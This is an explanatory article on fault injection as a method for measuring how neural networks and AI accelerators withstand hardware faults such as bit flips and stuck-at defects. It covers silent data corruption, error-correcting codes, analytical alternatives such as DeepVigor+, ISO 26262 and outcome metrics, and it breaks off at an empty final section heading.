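# Fault injection as a measure of how AI hardware withstands faults, and its limits for deployed systems

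## What is fault injection, and what kinds of hardware fault does it imitate?

Fault injection is "the deliberate insertion of faults into an operational system to determine its response" (Clark and Pradhan, 1995, *Fault injection*), though engineers also inject faults into simulations of chips that have not been built yet. In work on AI, the system is a neural network together with the chip that runs it, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) or another accelerator (a processor that does thousands of multiplications at once). In the simplest form of the procedure, researchers inject a fault, run the network, and compare the result with a golden reference, the result the same network gives without the fault (Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies*).

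Radiation can flip a bit stored in a chip, and a worn transistor can make a multiplier return a wrong product. Some of these faults crash the program or raise an alarm, but others replace a correct number with a wrong one and leave no other trace. Engineers call this silent data corruption (SDC), and Google, Meta and Alibaba have all reported it from their data centres. A neural network may or may not tolerate the wrong number, and fault injection is the main way to find out. Security researchers also use the term "fault injection" for attacks that induce faults deliberately, such as heating a memory chip until a security check fails. Their use of the term is different because an attacker wants the most useful fault, while a reliability engineer wants the kind that happens by accident.

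### Fault, error and failure

In reliability engineering, "fault", "error" and "failure" name three stages of one process. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error. In hardware, the fault is a physical defect or disturbance, the error is a wrong value inside the machine, and the failure occurs when the user receives a wrong answer or none.

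A neutron from a cosmic-ray shower can strike a GPU in a car and knock charged fragments out of the silicon. When one of these fragments crosses the depletion region of a transistor, a zone normally empty of free charge, it generates a current, as Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer explain in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (1997). A strong enough current flips the storage cell next to it, and the flipped cell is the fault. The register that contains the cell might then hold an enormous number instead of 0.5, which is the error. The error spreads to other values when the next multiplication uses that number. A failure occurs if the network then labels a pedestrian as a road sign and passes the label to the braking software.

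Many errors never lead to a failure, and Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why. The program may overwrite the register before reading it, or may never need the value. Some faults do not cause an error at first. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until some input or operating condition makes it produce an error. For example, a wire permanently stuck at 0 does no harm as long as the correct signal on it is 0.

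A component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it, so the right term depends on where one draws the system's boundary. This causes some confusion in the literature on neural networks. Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues (2021), in *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment*, write of placing *errors* in neurons, weights and input images and injecting *faults* into the hardware, which is consistent with the definitions. But most people call both operations fault injection. Strictly, a program that flips a bit in one of the network's numbers injects an error without specifying its physical cause. The review *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2024) separates the fault model, the assumed source of the problem, from the error model, its effect at the level under study, but acknowledges that the two tend to merge in purely software-level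 work.

### Transient, permanent and intermittent faults

A transient fault is a one-off disturbance that leaves the hardware undamaged. Radiation is the usual cause, but power supply disturbances can also cause one. Writing a new value into a flipped memory cell clears the fault.

A permanent fault is a lasting defect, and *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces such defects to three origins. Some chips leave the factory with defects that production tests missed. Others contain a weak structure that fails early in use. The rest wear out as currents gradually displace the metal in the wiring, insulating layers break down, and transistors switch more slowly. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a study of GPUs training large language models at ByteDance, reports that silent corruption often begins later in a device's life because of ageing.

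Slow transistors lead to the awkward kind of permanent fault, the intermittent one. A chip works to a clock, and each signal has to arrive at its register before the next tick. Designers leave some slack, the timing margin. A partly degraded transistor or wire uses up the slack on its path, and beyond some point the signal arrives late and the register stores the wrong value. Whether this happens depends on voltage, clock frequency, temperature and the data itself, so the same chip can compute correctly for hours and then go wrong under a heavier load. The defect is there all the time; the errors come and go. (Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" more broadly, for transient physical faults and for design flaws that surface only now and then, so the word needs checking from paper to paper.)

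Some experiments reproduce the physical disturbance by exposing a chip to radiation or an electromagnetic field, or by disturbing its power supply. Most injectors instead apply a fault model, a rule for what the fault does. The two most common are simple rules, the bit flip and the stuck-at fault. A bit flip inverts one stored bit once and represents a transient fault. A stuck-at fault holds one point of the circuit at 0 or 1 regardless of its input and represents a permanent fault. Tyagi and colleagues model intermittent faults by adding a probability. At a rate of 1.0 the fault corrupts every eligible step of the computation, and at lower rates it corrupts only some of them. Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues say the two classic rules do not cover the fault mechanisms of newer chips, such as delays, broken lines and unintended connections between wires. They note that researchers still use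 the rules widely because they are good enough for investigating fault tolerance, even at the application level.

### What error-correcting codes protect

An error-correcting code (ECC) protects large memories well against flipped bits. It adds check bits to each stored word, typically eight for every 64 bits of data. A circuit computes the check bits when the chip writes the word and recomputes them when the chip reads it. If one bit has flipped, the differences between the stored and recomputed check bits show which one, and the circuit flips it back. The circuit can detect two flipped bits but cannot locate them, and it may miss three or more. NVIDIA's documentation for its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs lists single-bit error correction, along with separate procedures for memory errors that the code cannot correct.

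Arithmetic is harder to protect than memory, which only has to return what was stored. A multiplier produces a new number, and the memory's check bits for the inputs don't show what that number should be. If a defective multiplier sends a wrong product to memory, the ECC circuit computes valid check bits for it, so later memory checks won't detect the error. Control logic, the circuits that schedule work and route data, is hard to protect for much the same reason. *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*, a study from Amazon, notes that ECC for on-chip memory and parity checks for networks leave some hardware blocks exposed. The brute-force remedy is to compute everything more than once. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, say this takes double the work to detect a wrong result and triple the work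 to correct one.

The easiest experiment is to flip a bit in a weight held in memory, but a GPU with ECC would normally repair that fault. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* leaves out studies that consider only this kind of fault.

### How an accelerator computes a network

A neural network consists of layers, and most of the computation in each layer is one matrix multiplication. Training sets the layer's weights, which form a matrix W. The values from the previous layer, called activations, form a matrix X with one row for each input, such as an image. The accelerator computes Y = XW and applies a simple function to each element, and the result becomes the next layer's X. Each element of Y is the sum of many products, each multiplying one activation by one weight.

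The weights are stored in the GPU's main memory. The GPU copies them block by block through its caches into registers beside the arithmetic circuits (in NVIDIA's chips, chiefly the tensor cores, which multiply small matrices). The activations take the same route but are short-lived, because each layer produces them and the next consumes them. The effect of an error therefore depends heavily on where it enters. A wrong activation in X corrupts a row of Y, which holds every output for that one image. A wrong weight in W corrupts a column, which holds one output for each image in the batch, and if the weight is wrong in main memory, it stays wrong until somebody reloads the model. An error in one of the sums corrupts a single element. During training, an error in a gradient, one of the numbers used to adjust the weights, passes into the weights and persists.

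A chip has far fewer arithmetic circuits than a layer has sums, so each circuit computes the values of many neurons in turn. Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues point out that a single permanent fault in one of these processing elements therefore amounts to many faulty neurons. An experiment that disables neurons one at a time, as if each had its own hardware, does not reproduce this effect.

### What one flipped bit does to a number

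How much damage a flipped bit does depends on how the chip stores numbers. The common 32-bit format, FP32, works like scientific notation in base two. Bit 31 holds the sign. Bits 23 to 30 hold the exponent, a whole number E from 0 to 255. Bits 0 to 22 hold the mantissa m, the digits after the point. Apart from its sign, the value is

1.m × 2^(E − 127)

with two exceptions. E = 255 stands for infinity, or for "not a number" (NaN) if the mantissa is not zero, and E = 0 is for zero and some extremely small numbers.

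The number 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹, so E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping bit 30, the top bit of the exponent, changes E to 11111110, or 254, and the stored value to 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The same flip turns 1.0 into infinity, because its exponent changes from 01111111 to 11111111, the code for infinity. It turns 2.0 into 0, because its exponent changes from 10000000 to all zeros.

| Stored value | Flipped bit | Value afterwards |
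|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 (top exponent bit) | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 1.0 | 30 | infinity |
| 1.5 | 30 | NaN |
| 2.0 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 22 (top mantissa bit) | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 (lowest mantissa bit) | about 0.50000006 |

The harm therefore depends on both the bit that flips and the value it belongs to. Changing 0.5 to 0.50000006 will hardly affect a network's output. The network may well tolerate a change from 0.5 to 0.75, or even from 2.0 to 0, since the latter removes only one term from a sum of perhaps thousands. A term of 10³⁸ dominates the sum, but even then the effect on the output is uncertain. If the faulty value is multiplied by a negative weight, the sum becomes hugely negative, and the rectifier (ReLU), a function commonly used between layers, replaces negative values with 0.

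The effect of a stuck-at fault also depends on the value it acts on. Bit 30 is 0 in every FP32 number smaller than 2 in magnitude, so a fault that holds this bit at 0 does not change those numbers, while one that holds it at 1 corrupts all of them.

The effect of a bit flip also depends on the number format, and AI accelerators use shorter formats to save time and memory. FP16 has only five exponent bits, and flipping the top one turns 0.5 into 32,768. BF16 keeps the eight exponent bits of FP32 and cuts the mantissa to seven, so the same flip turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, as in FP32. Tyagi and colleagues give 3.141 turning into 3248 as an example of the danger of exponent flips. One flipped bit cannot cause that change, because flipping a single exponent bit multiplies or divides a normal number by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, and this change is a factor of about a thousand. In either 16-bit format,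 it takes three flipped bits, two of them in the exponent.

### A campaign, step by step

The effect of a single injection depends heavily on which bit and which value it changes, so researchers run campaigns, planned series of injections whose outcomes they count. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe any campaign by four sets: the faults to inject, the inputs that activate them, the readouts to collect, and the measures to calculate from the readouts. They recommend statistically sampling both faults and inputs from those expected in operation.

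Tung and colleagues, for example, injected faults into a simulation of a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates, cut down to two of its processing blocks. They ran 63 small test programs that add and multiply numbers and matrices. For each program, the simulator first did a fault-free "golden run" and saved the memory that held the results. The researchers sampled points across the logic of the processing blocks and randomly assigned each a stuck-at-0 or stuck-at-1 fault, after discarding points that the program could not exercise. For one representative program, this check cut the candidates from 6,925 to 1,507.

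The simulator then runs the program again with a single fault in place, and the run ends in one of four ways. If it takes more than twice as long as the golden run, it counts as a hang. If the hardware raises a machine-check exception, the outcome is a detected unrecoverable error (DUE); many researchers also count crashes as DUEs. If the run finishes with neither problem, the simulator compares its memory with the golden copy. The fault was masked if the contents are identical, and any difference counts as silent data corruption. Some schemes add a category for errors that ECC or another mechanism has repaired. The simulator repeats this process for every fault on each program's list.

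In more than three million simulator hours, Tung and colleagues collected about 25,000 cases of silent corruption and 28,000 hangs and detected errors, so nearly half of the faults with any visible effect gave no warning. The modelled GPU had ECC on its caches and memory throughout. The study's comparison is strict enough to count 0.50000006 in place of 0.5 as corruption. A researcher who looks only at an image classifier's final label would call the same run masked.

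### Origins

Fault injection is older than AI hardware. Tsiang and Ulrich (1963), in *Automatic trouble diagnosis of complex logic circuits*, describe how Bell Telephone Laboratories deliberately put more than 50,000 known faults into the central control of an experimental electronic telephone exchange. To help with repairs, Bell's engineers recorded how the exchange's own diagnostic program responded to each fault, and a computer sorted the responses into a dictionary in which a maintenance worker could look up which part to replace. The dictionary ran to 1,290 pages, according to TIME's *Resourceful Machine*. Later engineers used fault injection to test fault-tolerant computers, which have spare parts and checking circuits meant to help them survive faults. By the 1980s and 1990s they had a range of tools. Messaline, from the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, forced wrong signals onto the pins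 of chips, and engineers used it on a computerised railway control system. FIST, from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, exposed a processor to heavy ions in a vacuum chamber, with a second processor beside it as the reference. Other tools, such as Xception from the University of Coimbra, needed no special equipment because they used software to change registers and memory. Hsueh and colleagues report that in experiments with Xception, up to 73 per cent of the faults injected into certain processor units produced undetected wrong results.

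## Why is fault injection used more than other ways of assessing resilience?

Most researchers who assess how neural networks withstand hardware faults use fault injection. *A Systematic Literature Review on Hardware Reliability Assessment Methods* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) covered 139 papers from 2017 to 2022. Of these, 125, or 90 per cent, used fault injection, 11 used analytical methods, which calculate the effect of a fault from the structure of the network, and three combined the two. The review counts tests that expose a chip to a particle beam as fault injection.

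*Resilience of Deep Learning applications*, which covers January 2019 to March 2024, shows the same pattern. Of the 76 technical papers it classifies, 55 assess resilience and the other 21 only propose ways to protect a network. The review's main table lists some form of injection for 54 of the 55 and an analytical method for the other. This slightly understates the analytical work, because the table lists SERN under simulation. SERN is a formula for estimating how often faults cause misclassification, and its inventors used simulation to check it. The two surveys cover overlapping periods, so they count some of the same papers.

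Researchers continued to use fault injection when they began studying large language models. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) introduces an injector called LLMFI because earlier tools handled only fixed model architectures or ignored the separate stages in which a language model processes a prompt and generates text. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injects bit flips into individual GPU instructions.

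None of this proves that injection is the best method. In their survey, Ahmadilivani and colleagues suggest that it is common partly because the first people to study the reliability of neural networks, a topic that took off only in 2017, used the methods they knew from the older field of hardware reliability. Convenience is another reason. According to *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024), most evaluations corrupt the network's numbers without modelling the chip, because this is easy and fast, and they neglect the resulting inaccuracy. There are also better reasons to use injection.

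### Natural faults are too rare

If one device suffers a fault every million hours of operation on average, somebody watching it would wait about 114 years, on average, for the first fault.

A data centre with 10,000 such devices would have a fault about every four days, but most faults do no harm. If one fault in 50 changes the network's answer, an engineer who wants to study 100 wrong answers needs about 5,000 faults, which would take the data centre 57 years to produce. A program that injects one fault per second would produce them in under an hour and a half. The fault rate here is only an illustration, but the real rate would have to be about 3,000 times higher to cut the data centre's wait to a week.

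Observing a fleet of working machines reveals real faults, so nobody has to guess a fault model. But silent corruption triggers no alert. Operators find it by running tests with known answers, or by noticing a wrong result later, when it may be impossible to work out which circuit failed and what it was computing. Fleet data also arrive too late for designers who need to assess a chip before it is manufactured.

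### What injection offers

Engineers can inject faults into a simulation long before they have a chip. If they corrupt only the network's own numbers, they can start as soon as it is trained. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* counts this as a major advantage, because tests on real hardware usually come late in the design process, when changes are expensive.

Injected faults are also repeatable. An engineer can flip the same bit at the same moment on the same input, first in an unprotected network and then in a protected one, and attribute any difference to the protection. Ranger, a technique that clips values outside the range a layer normally produces, was evaluated by injection. Testing it with natural faults would have meant waiting for enough of them to strike both the protected and unprotected networks, then accounting for differences between the faults.

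In a simulation, the engineer can save every intermediate value, compare it with the golden run and follow an error from layer to layer. In their survey, Ahmadilivani and colleagues rate the visibility of an error's path as high in simulation, moderate when a tool injects faults into working hardware, and low in a particle beam, where the experimenter doesn't control which circuit the particles hit. They say injection in general offers the widest choice of fault models and of ways to measure the result, while the analytical methods they reviewed handled only a few fault models.

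Apart from the need to choose a realistic fault model, the main drawback of fault injection is the number of possible faults. *HarDNN* (2020) notes that a program can consist of billions of operations, with many possible errors for each. A language model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has 128 billion possible single-bit faults in its weights alone. At one second per run, trying them all on a single prompt would take about 4,000 years. Researchers therefore inject only a sample of the faults, and they don't know what any particular untested fault would do. Analytical methods are meant to avoid this problem.

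### Counting the bits that matter

Processor designers had an analytical method before anyone applied one to neural networks. It starts from the fact that many of the bits in a processor are irrelevant to the program's result at any given moment. Designers call a bit ACE (from "architecturally correct execution") while the correct result depends on it. The architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) of a structure, such as a set of registers, is the average share of its bits that are ACE:

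AVF = (ACE bits, summed over all clock cycles) / (bits in the structure × number of cycles)

Over 1,000 clock cycles, a program writes a value into a 32-bit register at cycle 100, reads it for the last time at cycle 400 and does not use the register again. If all 32 bits matter to the result, the register is ACE for 300 of the 1,000 cycles, and its AVF is 30 per cent. A bit flip at cycle 700 does no harm because the program never reads the register after cycle 400.

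The designer needs only one fault-free simulation of the program to calculate the architectural vulnerability factor (AVF), using a record of when the program writes and reads each register. Getting the same coverage by fault injection would take 32,000 runs, one for each bit at each cycle.

It is hard to decide which bits matter. A cautious analyst counts a bit as ACE unless it is proven otherwise, and so tends to overestimate the danger. For neural networks the overestimate can be large. For example, the analyst would normally count the lowest bit of an activation because it enters the next layer's sums, but flipping it will almost never change the label the network gives an image. Finding out which changes do alter the label requires analysing the network itself.

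### Ranking the parts of a network

The analytical methods in the survey by Ahmadilivani and colleagues do analyse the network. One group uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's decisions. It divides the winning class's score backwards, layer by layer, among the neurons that contributed to it. Each neuron's share is averaged over many images to give the neuron a score. The hypothesis is that the neurons that contribute most also do the most damage when they go wrong.

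A second group of methods uses gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each neuron's value changes. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all neurons, which takes far less computation than injecting faults into each neuron in turn. But gradients describe the effect of small changes, so they poorly predict the effect of the very large change in value that a flipped exponent bit can cause.

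SERN belongs to a third group of methods, which estimate resilience from simple properties of the network. SERN treats an operation as critical if its result is not zero, and estimates the misclassification rate from the share of critical operations in the faulty layer and the layers after it. The survey found the methods in this group to be the fastest and the least accurate.

Engineers can use relevance scores and gradients to decide which neurons to protect first, but not to find the probability that a fault will change the network's answer, which a safety assessment requires. The inventors of all these methods also checked them against fault injection, so the alternatives still depend on it as the standard of accuracy.

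### DeepVigor

*DeepVigor* (2023) was an attempt to get actual probabilities with less work. The method finds how large an error in a neuron must be to change the network's answer, then counts how many of the possible faults produce an error that large.

A small example shows why this saves effort. Suppose that a network gives "pedestrian" a score of 4 and "road sign" a score of 3. One neuron, whose value is 0.5, feeds the first score with a weight of 0.5 and the second with a weight of 0.7. If a fault changes the neuron's value by δ, the scores become

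pedestrian: 4 + 0.5δ
road sign: 3 + 0.7δ

The label changes only when δ exceeds 5. The value 0.5 has 32 bits in the FP32 format, and only flipping the top exponent bit adds more than 5. A random bit flip in this neuron therefore has a 1/32 probability, or about 3 per cent, of changing the label. An injection campaign would need 32 runs to establish this.

Neurons further from the output have no such simple formula, because their values pass through several more layers. *DeepVigor* finds the threshold for each one by adding an error to the neuron, running the rest of the network, checking the label and adjusting the error, so the method is only semi-analytical. It needs 9.1 runs per neuron on average, compared with 32 for exhaustive injection. The researchers tested it by injecting faults into six networks. In every layer, it correctly predicted whether a fault would change the label at least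 99.9 per cent of the time.

Even so, 9.1 runs for every neuron is too slow for a large network. Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues (2024), in *DeepVigor+*, describe a faster version for convolutional networks, the kind commonly used to classify images. For each neuron it works as follows:

1. The program flips the lowest bit in all the neuron's inputs at once, notes how much each input has changed, and multiplies each change by the weight on that input. This gives the error that each flip would cause in the neuron's output if it happened alone. The program does the same for the other 31 bits.
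2. It sorts these errors into bins whose boundaries are powers of two, from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2¹⁰, with separate bins for negative errors. It ignores smaller errors and treats larger ones as always harmful.
3. It adds 1 to the neuron's output, runs the rest of the network and calculates a gradient. If the gradient is zero, it assumes that no positive error in this neuron matters. Otherwise it tries other powers of two until it has found the point at which the label changes. It then repeats the search for negative errors.
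4. It adds up the share of errors that lie beyond the two thresholds. This share is the neuron's vulnerability factor, the probability that a random flip in its inputs changes the label.

The program saves much more computation for faults in weights. A convolutional layer produces each output channel by applying the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image, so a wrong weight disturbs the whole channel. The program adds its test error to the entire channel and searches for one pair of thresholds per channel and image, instead of running the network for every bit of every weight.

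The last saving comes from sampling. The quick version of the method analyses 10 per cent of the channels in each layer and only a few neurons or weights in each of those. For ResNet-34, an image classifier with 36 convolutional layers, the numbers of runs for activations and weights together are:

| Method | Runs of the network |
|---|---|
| Exhaustive injection | about 791 million |
| Full *DeepVigor+* analysis | about 29 million |
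| Sampled injection | about 654,000 |
| Sampled *DeepVigor+* analysis | about 43,000 |

On one NVIDIA A100 GPU, the full analysis of ResNet-34 takes 18.5 days and the sampled analysis takes 46 minutes. Across the six networks in the *DeepVigor+* study, the sampled analysis needed 15 to 27 times fewer runs than the form of sampled injection that needed the fewest.

### How good a substitute is it?

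To check the accuracy of *DeepVigor+*, Ahmadilivani and colleagues injected every possible single-bit fault into the weights of 15 per cent of the channels. The full analysis differed from injection by an average of 0.82 to 0.98 percentage points per channel, within their target of one point. But an error of 0.9 points is large relative to the smallest overall probabilities that the method estimates. Its estimates of the probability that a fault changes the label range from 1.19 per cent for the network VGG-16 to 2.76 per cent for MobileNetV2.

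Some of the method's errors for individual channels may cancel out in the average for a whole network. But the researchers identify one cause that always makes the method overestimate harm. The method counts every very large error as harmful, although the network masks some of them.

*DeepVigor+* acknowledges that its sampled analysis, though faster than sampled injection, is less accurate. The injection campaign takes so long because it samples each layer separately to get an estimate for each one. A single figure for the whole network, to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence, needs only about 9,600 random injections, fewer than the 43,000 runs of *DeepVigor+*. Ahmadilivani and colleagues object that a pooled sample of this kind is not accurate enough for neural networks. The objection is fair when the aim is to decide which layers to protect, since a pooled sample may contain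 very few faults from a small layer, but it is much weaker for the single overall figure.

The strongest argument for the analytical approach is its coverage, not its speed. A campaign of 10,000 injections might not include the one weight whose corruption makes a car's vision system miss pedestrians. A full analysis examines every neuron and channel, so it can list those where faults are dangerous, and engineers can then duplicate only those computations. Once engineers know how large an error a neuron tolerates, they can also reuse that threshold for any fault that changes only that neuron's output, whether it flips one bit or five. An injection campaign must be rerun for each new fault model.

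But these results hold only under the method's assumptions. *DeepVigor+* handles single-bit faults in the convolutional layers of image classifiers that use 32-bit numbers. It covers every fault only for the images analysed, normally 100, though changing the number from 20 to 200 moved the overall result by less than 0.05 percentage points. It also assumes that every error beyond a threshold is harmful and that a zero gradient at one point rules out harm further on, neither of which is always true. Most importantly, it considers one wrong input or weight at a time. A permanent fault in a multiplier corrupts many neurons in every run, and separate thresholds for each neuron do not show the combined effect, whereas an injector can corrupt them all and run the network.

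The researchers expect they can extend the method to transformers, the networks behind language models, but this would require a new analysis of how errors spread through a transformer's operations. An injection tool also needs adapting to a new architecture, but its user doesn't have to work out the effects of a fault in advance, because running the network produces them.

### Combining the two

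Hybrid methods use injection for the parts of the problem that are hard to calculate, and calculation for the rest. FIdelity, one of three hybrid methods in the survey by Ahmadilivani and colleagues, estimates how often transient faults in an accelerator lead to failures. Its inventors analysed the accelerator's design to work out which of the network's values each storage cell affects, and how often the cell is in use. They then injected errors into those values in ordinary software to find out how often the network masks them. This method accounts for the hardware without a slow simulation of the whole chip, but it requires detailed knowledge of the chip's design, which manufacturers often keep secret.

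Another hybrid method injects faults into a random selection of a network's weights and measures the loss of accuracy. It then trains a statistical model to predict the loss for the other weights from features such as a weight's size, its gradient and its layer. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* takes a similar approach to language models. It uses injection to measure how often a bit flip in each type of GPU instruction leads to a faulty output, then uses these rates to approximate the vulnerability of the whole model. These methods still get their data from injection, but the calculations reduce how much data researchers need.

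### What safety standards ask for

Carmakers also have reason to inject faults because ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, recommends it. The standard grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. Engineers have to show that a system's safety mechanisms, such as an error-correcting circuit or a second processor that checks the first, catch the faults they are meant to catch. The hardware part of the standard's 2018 edition lists fault injection among the tests for this, recommending it at levels A and B and highly recommending it at C and D. A developer may substitute another method but has to justify the choice. The standard's guidance on semiconductors also describes injection as a way to estimate what share of faults a safety mechanism detects.

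Observation alone would not be enough to verify that hardware meets the standard's numerical targets. For level D, one accepted target is less than one dangerous failure from random hardware faults per 100 million hours of operation. A single vehicle would take more than 11,000 years to run for that many hours. Manufacturers instead estimate how often faults occur and what share of them the safety mechanisms catch, then calculate the rate of dangerous failures from the two estimates.

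These requirements mainly concern whether a safety mechanism detects a fault, and don't directly address how well a neural network tolerates undetected faults. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, builds on ISO 26262 and covers random hardware errors in AI components, design errors, and the wrong answers that a network can give on fault-free hardware.

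## What does a fault injection campaign measure?

A campaign estimates the conditional probability of a bad outcome given that a fault of the assumed kind has occurred. If 200 of 10,000 injected bit flips end in silent data corruption (SDC), the estimated SDC probability is 2 per cent. Because the researchers caused all 10,000 faults themselves, the results do not show how often faults occur naturally, so the 2 per cent is not an estimate of how many of the network's answers will be wrong in use.

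Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015), in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, show how the two quantities combine for a single run of a program. With the vertical bar read as "given",

P(failure) ≈ P(failure | one fault) × P(one fault)

The exact formula has further terms for two or more faults, but these are tiny. Schirmeier and colleagues averaged three published error rates for computer memory and applied the result to a program that runs for one second and uses one mebibyte. The probability that one fault hits the program is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³, and the probability that two do is about 9 × 10⁻²⁷. This is why most campaigns inject only one fault per run. If the program's SDC probability is 2 per cent, the chance that a given run silently produces wrong output is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

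Many papers call the SDC probability the "SDC rate", which makes it easy to mistake for a frequency. For example, Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) say the SDC rate measures how often a device fails, and contrast it with a network's accuracy given that an error has occurred. But when the "rate" is a share of injected faults, it is also conditional on a fault having occurred.

### From probability to failure rate

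Engineers measure failure rates in FIT, short for failures in time. One FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. To get a failure rate from a campaign, they need the raw fault rate of each hardware structure, meaning how often faults occur in it, whether or not they do any harm. Then

failure rate = sum over structures of (raw fault rate × probability that a fault causes a failure)

*Architectural-Space Exploration of Heterogeneous Reliability and Checkpointing Modes for Out-of-Order Superscalar Processors* (2018) uses the same product for each processor component, with the architectural vulnerability factor as the probability.

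Suppose an accelerator has only two structures, each with a raw fault rate of 100 FIT per megabit. These values are invented.

| Structure | Size | Raw fault rate | SDC probability | Rate of silent corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic registers | 0.1 Mbit | 10 FIT | 10% | 1 FIT |
| On-chip buffer | 20 Mbit | 2,000 FIT | 1% | 20 FIT |

A fault in the registers is ten times as likely to corrupt the result as a fault in the buffer, but the buffer is 200 times as large and causes 20 of the 21 FIT. An error-correcting code that repaired 99 per cent of the buffer's faults would reduce the total to 1.2 FIT. An engineer who went by the SDC probabilities alone would protect the registers first, which would reduce the total by at most 1 FIT.

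Buffers can dominate the failure rate in real designs as well. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, simulated faults in accelerators running four image classifiers. In an accelerator called Eyeriss, some of the buffers that keep data close to the arithmetic circuits could raise the overall failure rate more than a hundredfold. This is partly because of their size and partly because the chip may reuse a faulty value in a buffer many times, whereas it reads a faulty value in an arithmetic circuit's latch only once. Without protection, the accelerator alone could have a failure rate orders of magnitude above the 10 FIT that Li and colleagues take from ISO 26262 as the limit for the whole chip.

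The raw fault rate has to come from somewhere else, such as a radiation test or a manufacturer's records, and it depends on the environment. A GPU in a satellite is exposed to far more radiation than the same GPU on the ground. The same campaign would give the same SDC probability for both, although their failure rates would be very different.

The rate at which permanent faults appear doesn't give the rate of wrong answers, because one such fault can spoil many answers. A multiplier with a stuck wire may spoil thousands before anybody replaces the chip, while a transient fault can usually spoil only one or a few.

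### Vulnerability factors

A vulnerability factor is the probability that a fault in one part of a system, if it occurs, makes the output incorrect. *PVF* (Jiao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the version used at Meta, the parameter vulnerability factor, in which the fault is the corruption of a particular parameter or a random one from a chosen group. The factor is D/N, where N is the number of injections, made with different random faults and inputs, and D is the number that turned a correct prediction into an incorrect one. Meta used it to decide how to manage errors in its own AI chip, MTIA.

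Their main example is a recommendation model that predicts whether a user will click on something. Most of its parameters are in embedding tables, which hold a list of numbers for each input category. A much smaller block of layers, the top MLP, produces the final prediction. Each experiment flipped one bit, and there were a million experiments per group. The factor was 0.4 per cent for the top MLP and below 0.0001 per cent for most embedding tables. A single prediction reads only a few rows of a table, so the model rarely uses the corrupted one.

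This difference of more than 4,000 times does not account for the number of parameters, which is about 540 million in the embedding tables together and 320,001 in the top MLP. If faults strike all stored bits equally often, the tables receive about 1,700 times as many faults, and the top MLP's contribution to the failure rate might be only 2.4 times that of the tables.

The same effect appears among the tables, the smallest of which has 48 parameters. Jiao and colleagues found that a table's factor is roughly inversely proportional to its size, but they note that smaller tables are less likely to be hit. If the proportion were exact, the two effects would cancel, and every table would contribute equally to the failure rate.

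### What counts as a bad outcome

The probability also depends on what the researchers count as a bad outcome. Suppose an image classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly without a fault, and a fault changes 30 of the labels. Of these, 15 go from right to wrong, 10 from wrong to right, and 5 from one wrong label to another.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Change of the top-ranked class | 3% of images |
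| Correct label becomes wrong | 1.5% of images |
| Loss of accuracy | 0.5 percentage points |

A strict comparison of the network's output scores might flag all 1,000 images.

Average accuracy also does not show how the damage is distributed across faults. If every fault lowers accuracy from 80 to 79 per cent, the average loss is one point. The average is the same if 79 out of 80 faults do nothing and the other reduces accuracy to zero. An operator would probably notice the collapse, but might never notice a steady one-point loss.

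None of these measures reflects how serious a mistake is. Li and colleagues give the example of a fault that makes a network label an oncoming truck as a bird, so the car may not brake. Labelling the truck as a bus would count equally as a change of class, though the car would presumably still brake. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* accordingly treats safety and reliability as separate attributes when it classifies studies.

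Researchers also have to decide whether to count detected unrecoverable errors (DUEs). A system crash in a data centre may require only a restart, while in a moving car it could be as dangerous as a wrong label. Some studies add the SDC and DUE shares together, and others report only the SDC share.

Language models make the choice harder because there are many acceptable ways to write an answer. If a fault changes "The total is 12" to "So the total is 12", the model's output tokens (words or pieces of words) differ, but the answer is still correct. Researchers can count changed tokens, check the final answer, or compute a score. BLEU and chrF++ score a translation by its overlap with a reference translation, and ROUGE does much the same for summaries. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts a given text.

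One experiment shows how much the choice of criterion matters. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, tested a mixture-of-experts model, in which small "gate" layers choose which parts of the network, the experts, process each token. They injected faults only into the gates while the model translated German into English. In 78.6 per cent of runs the model chose different experts, and in 47.4 per cent of those runs at least one output token changed. By the strictest criterion, which counts any changed token, at least 37 per cent of the faults caused silent corruption. But translation quality fell by only 2.1 per cent as measured by BLEU and 1.8 per cent as measured by chrF++.

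### Faults in GPU instructions

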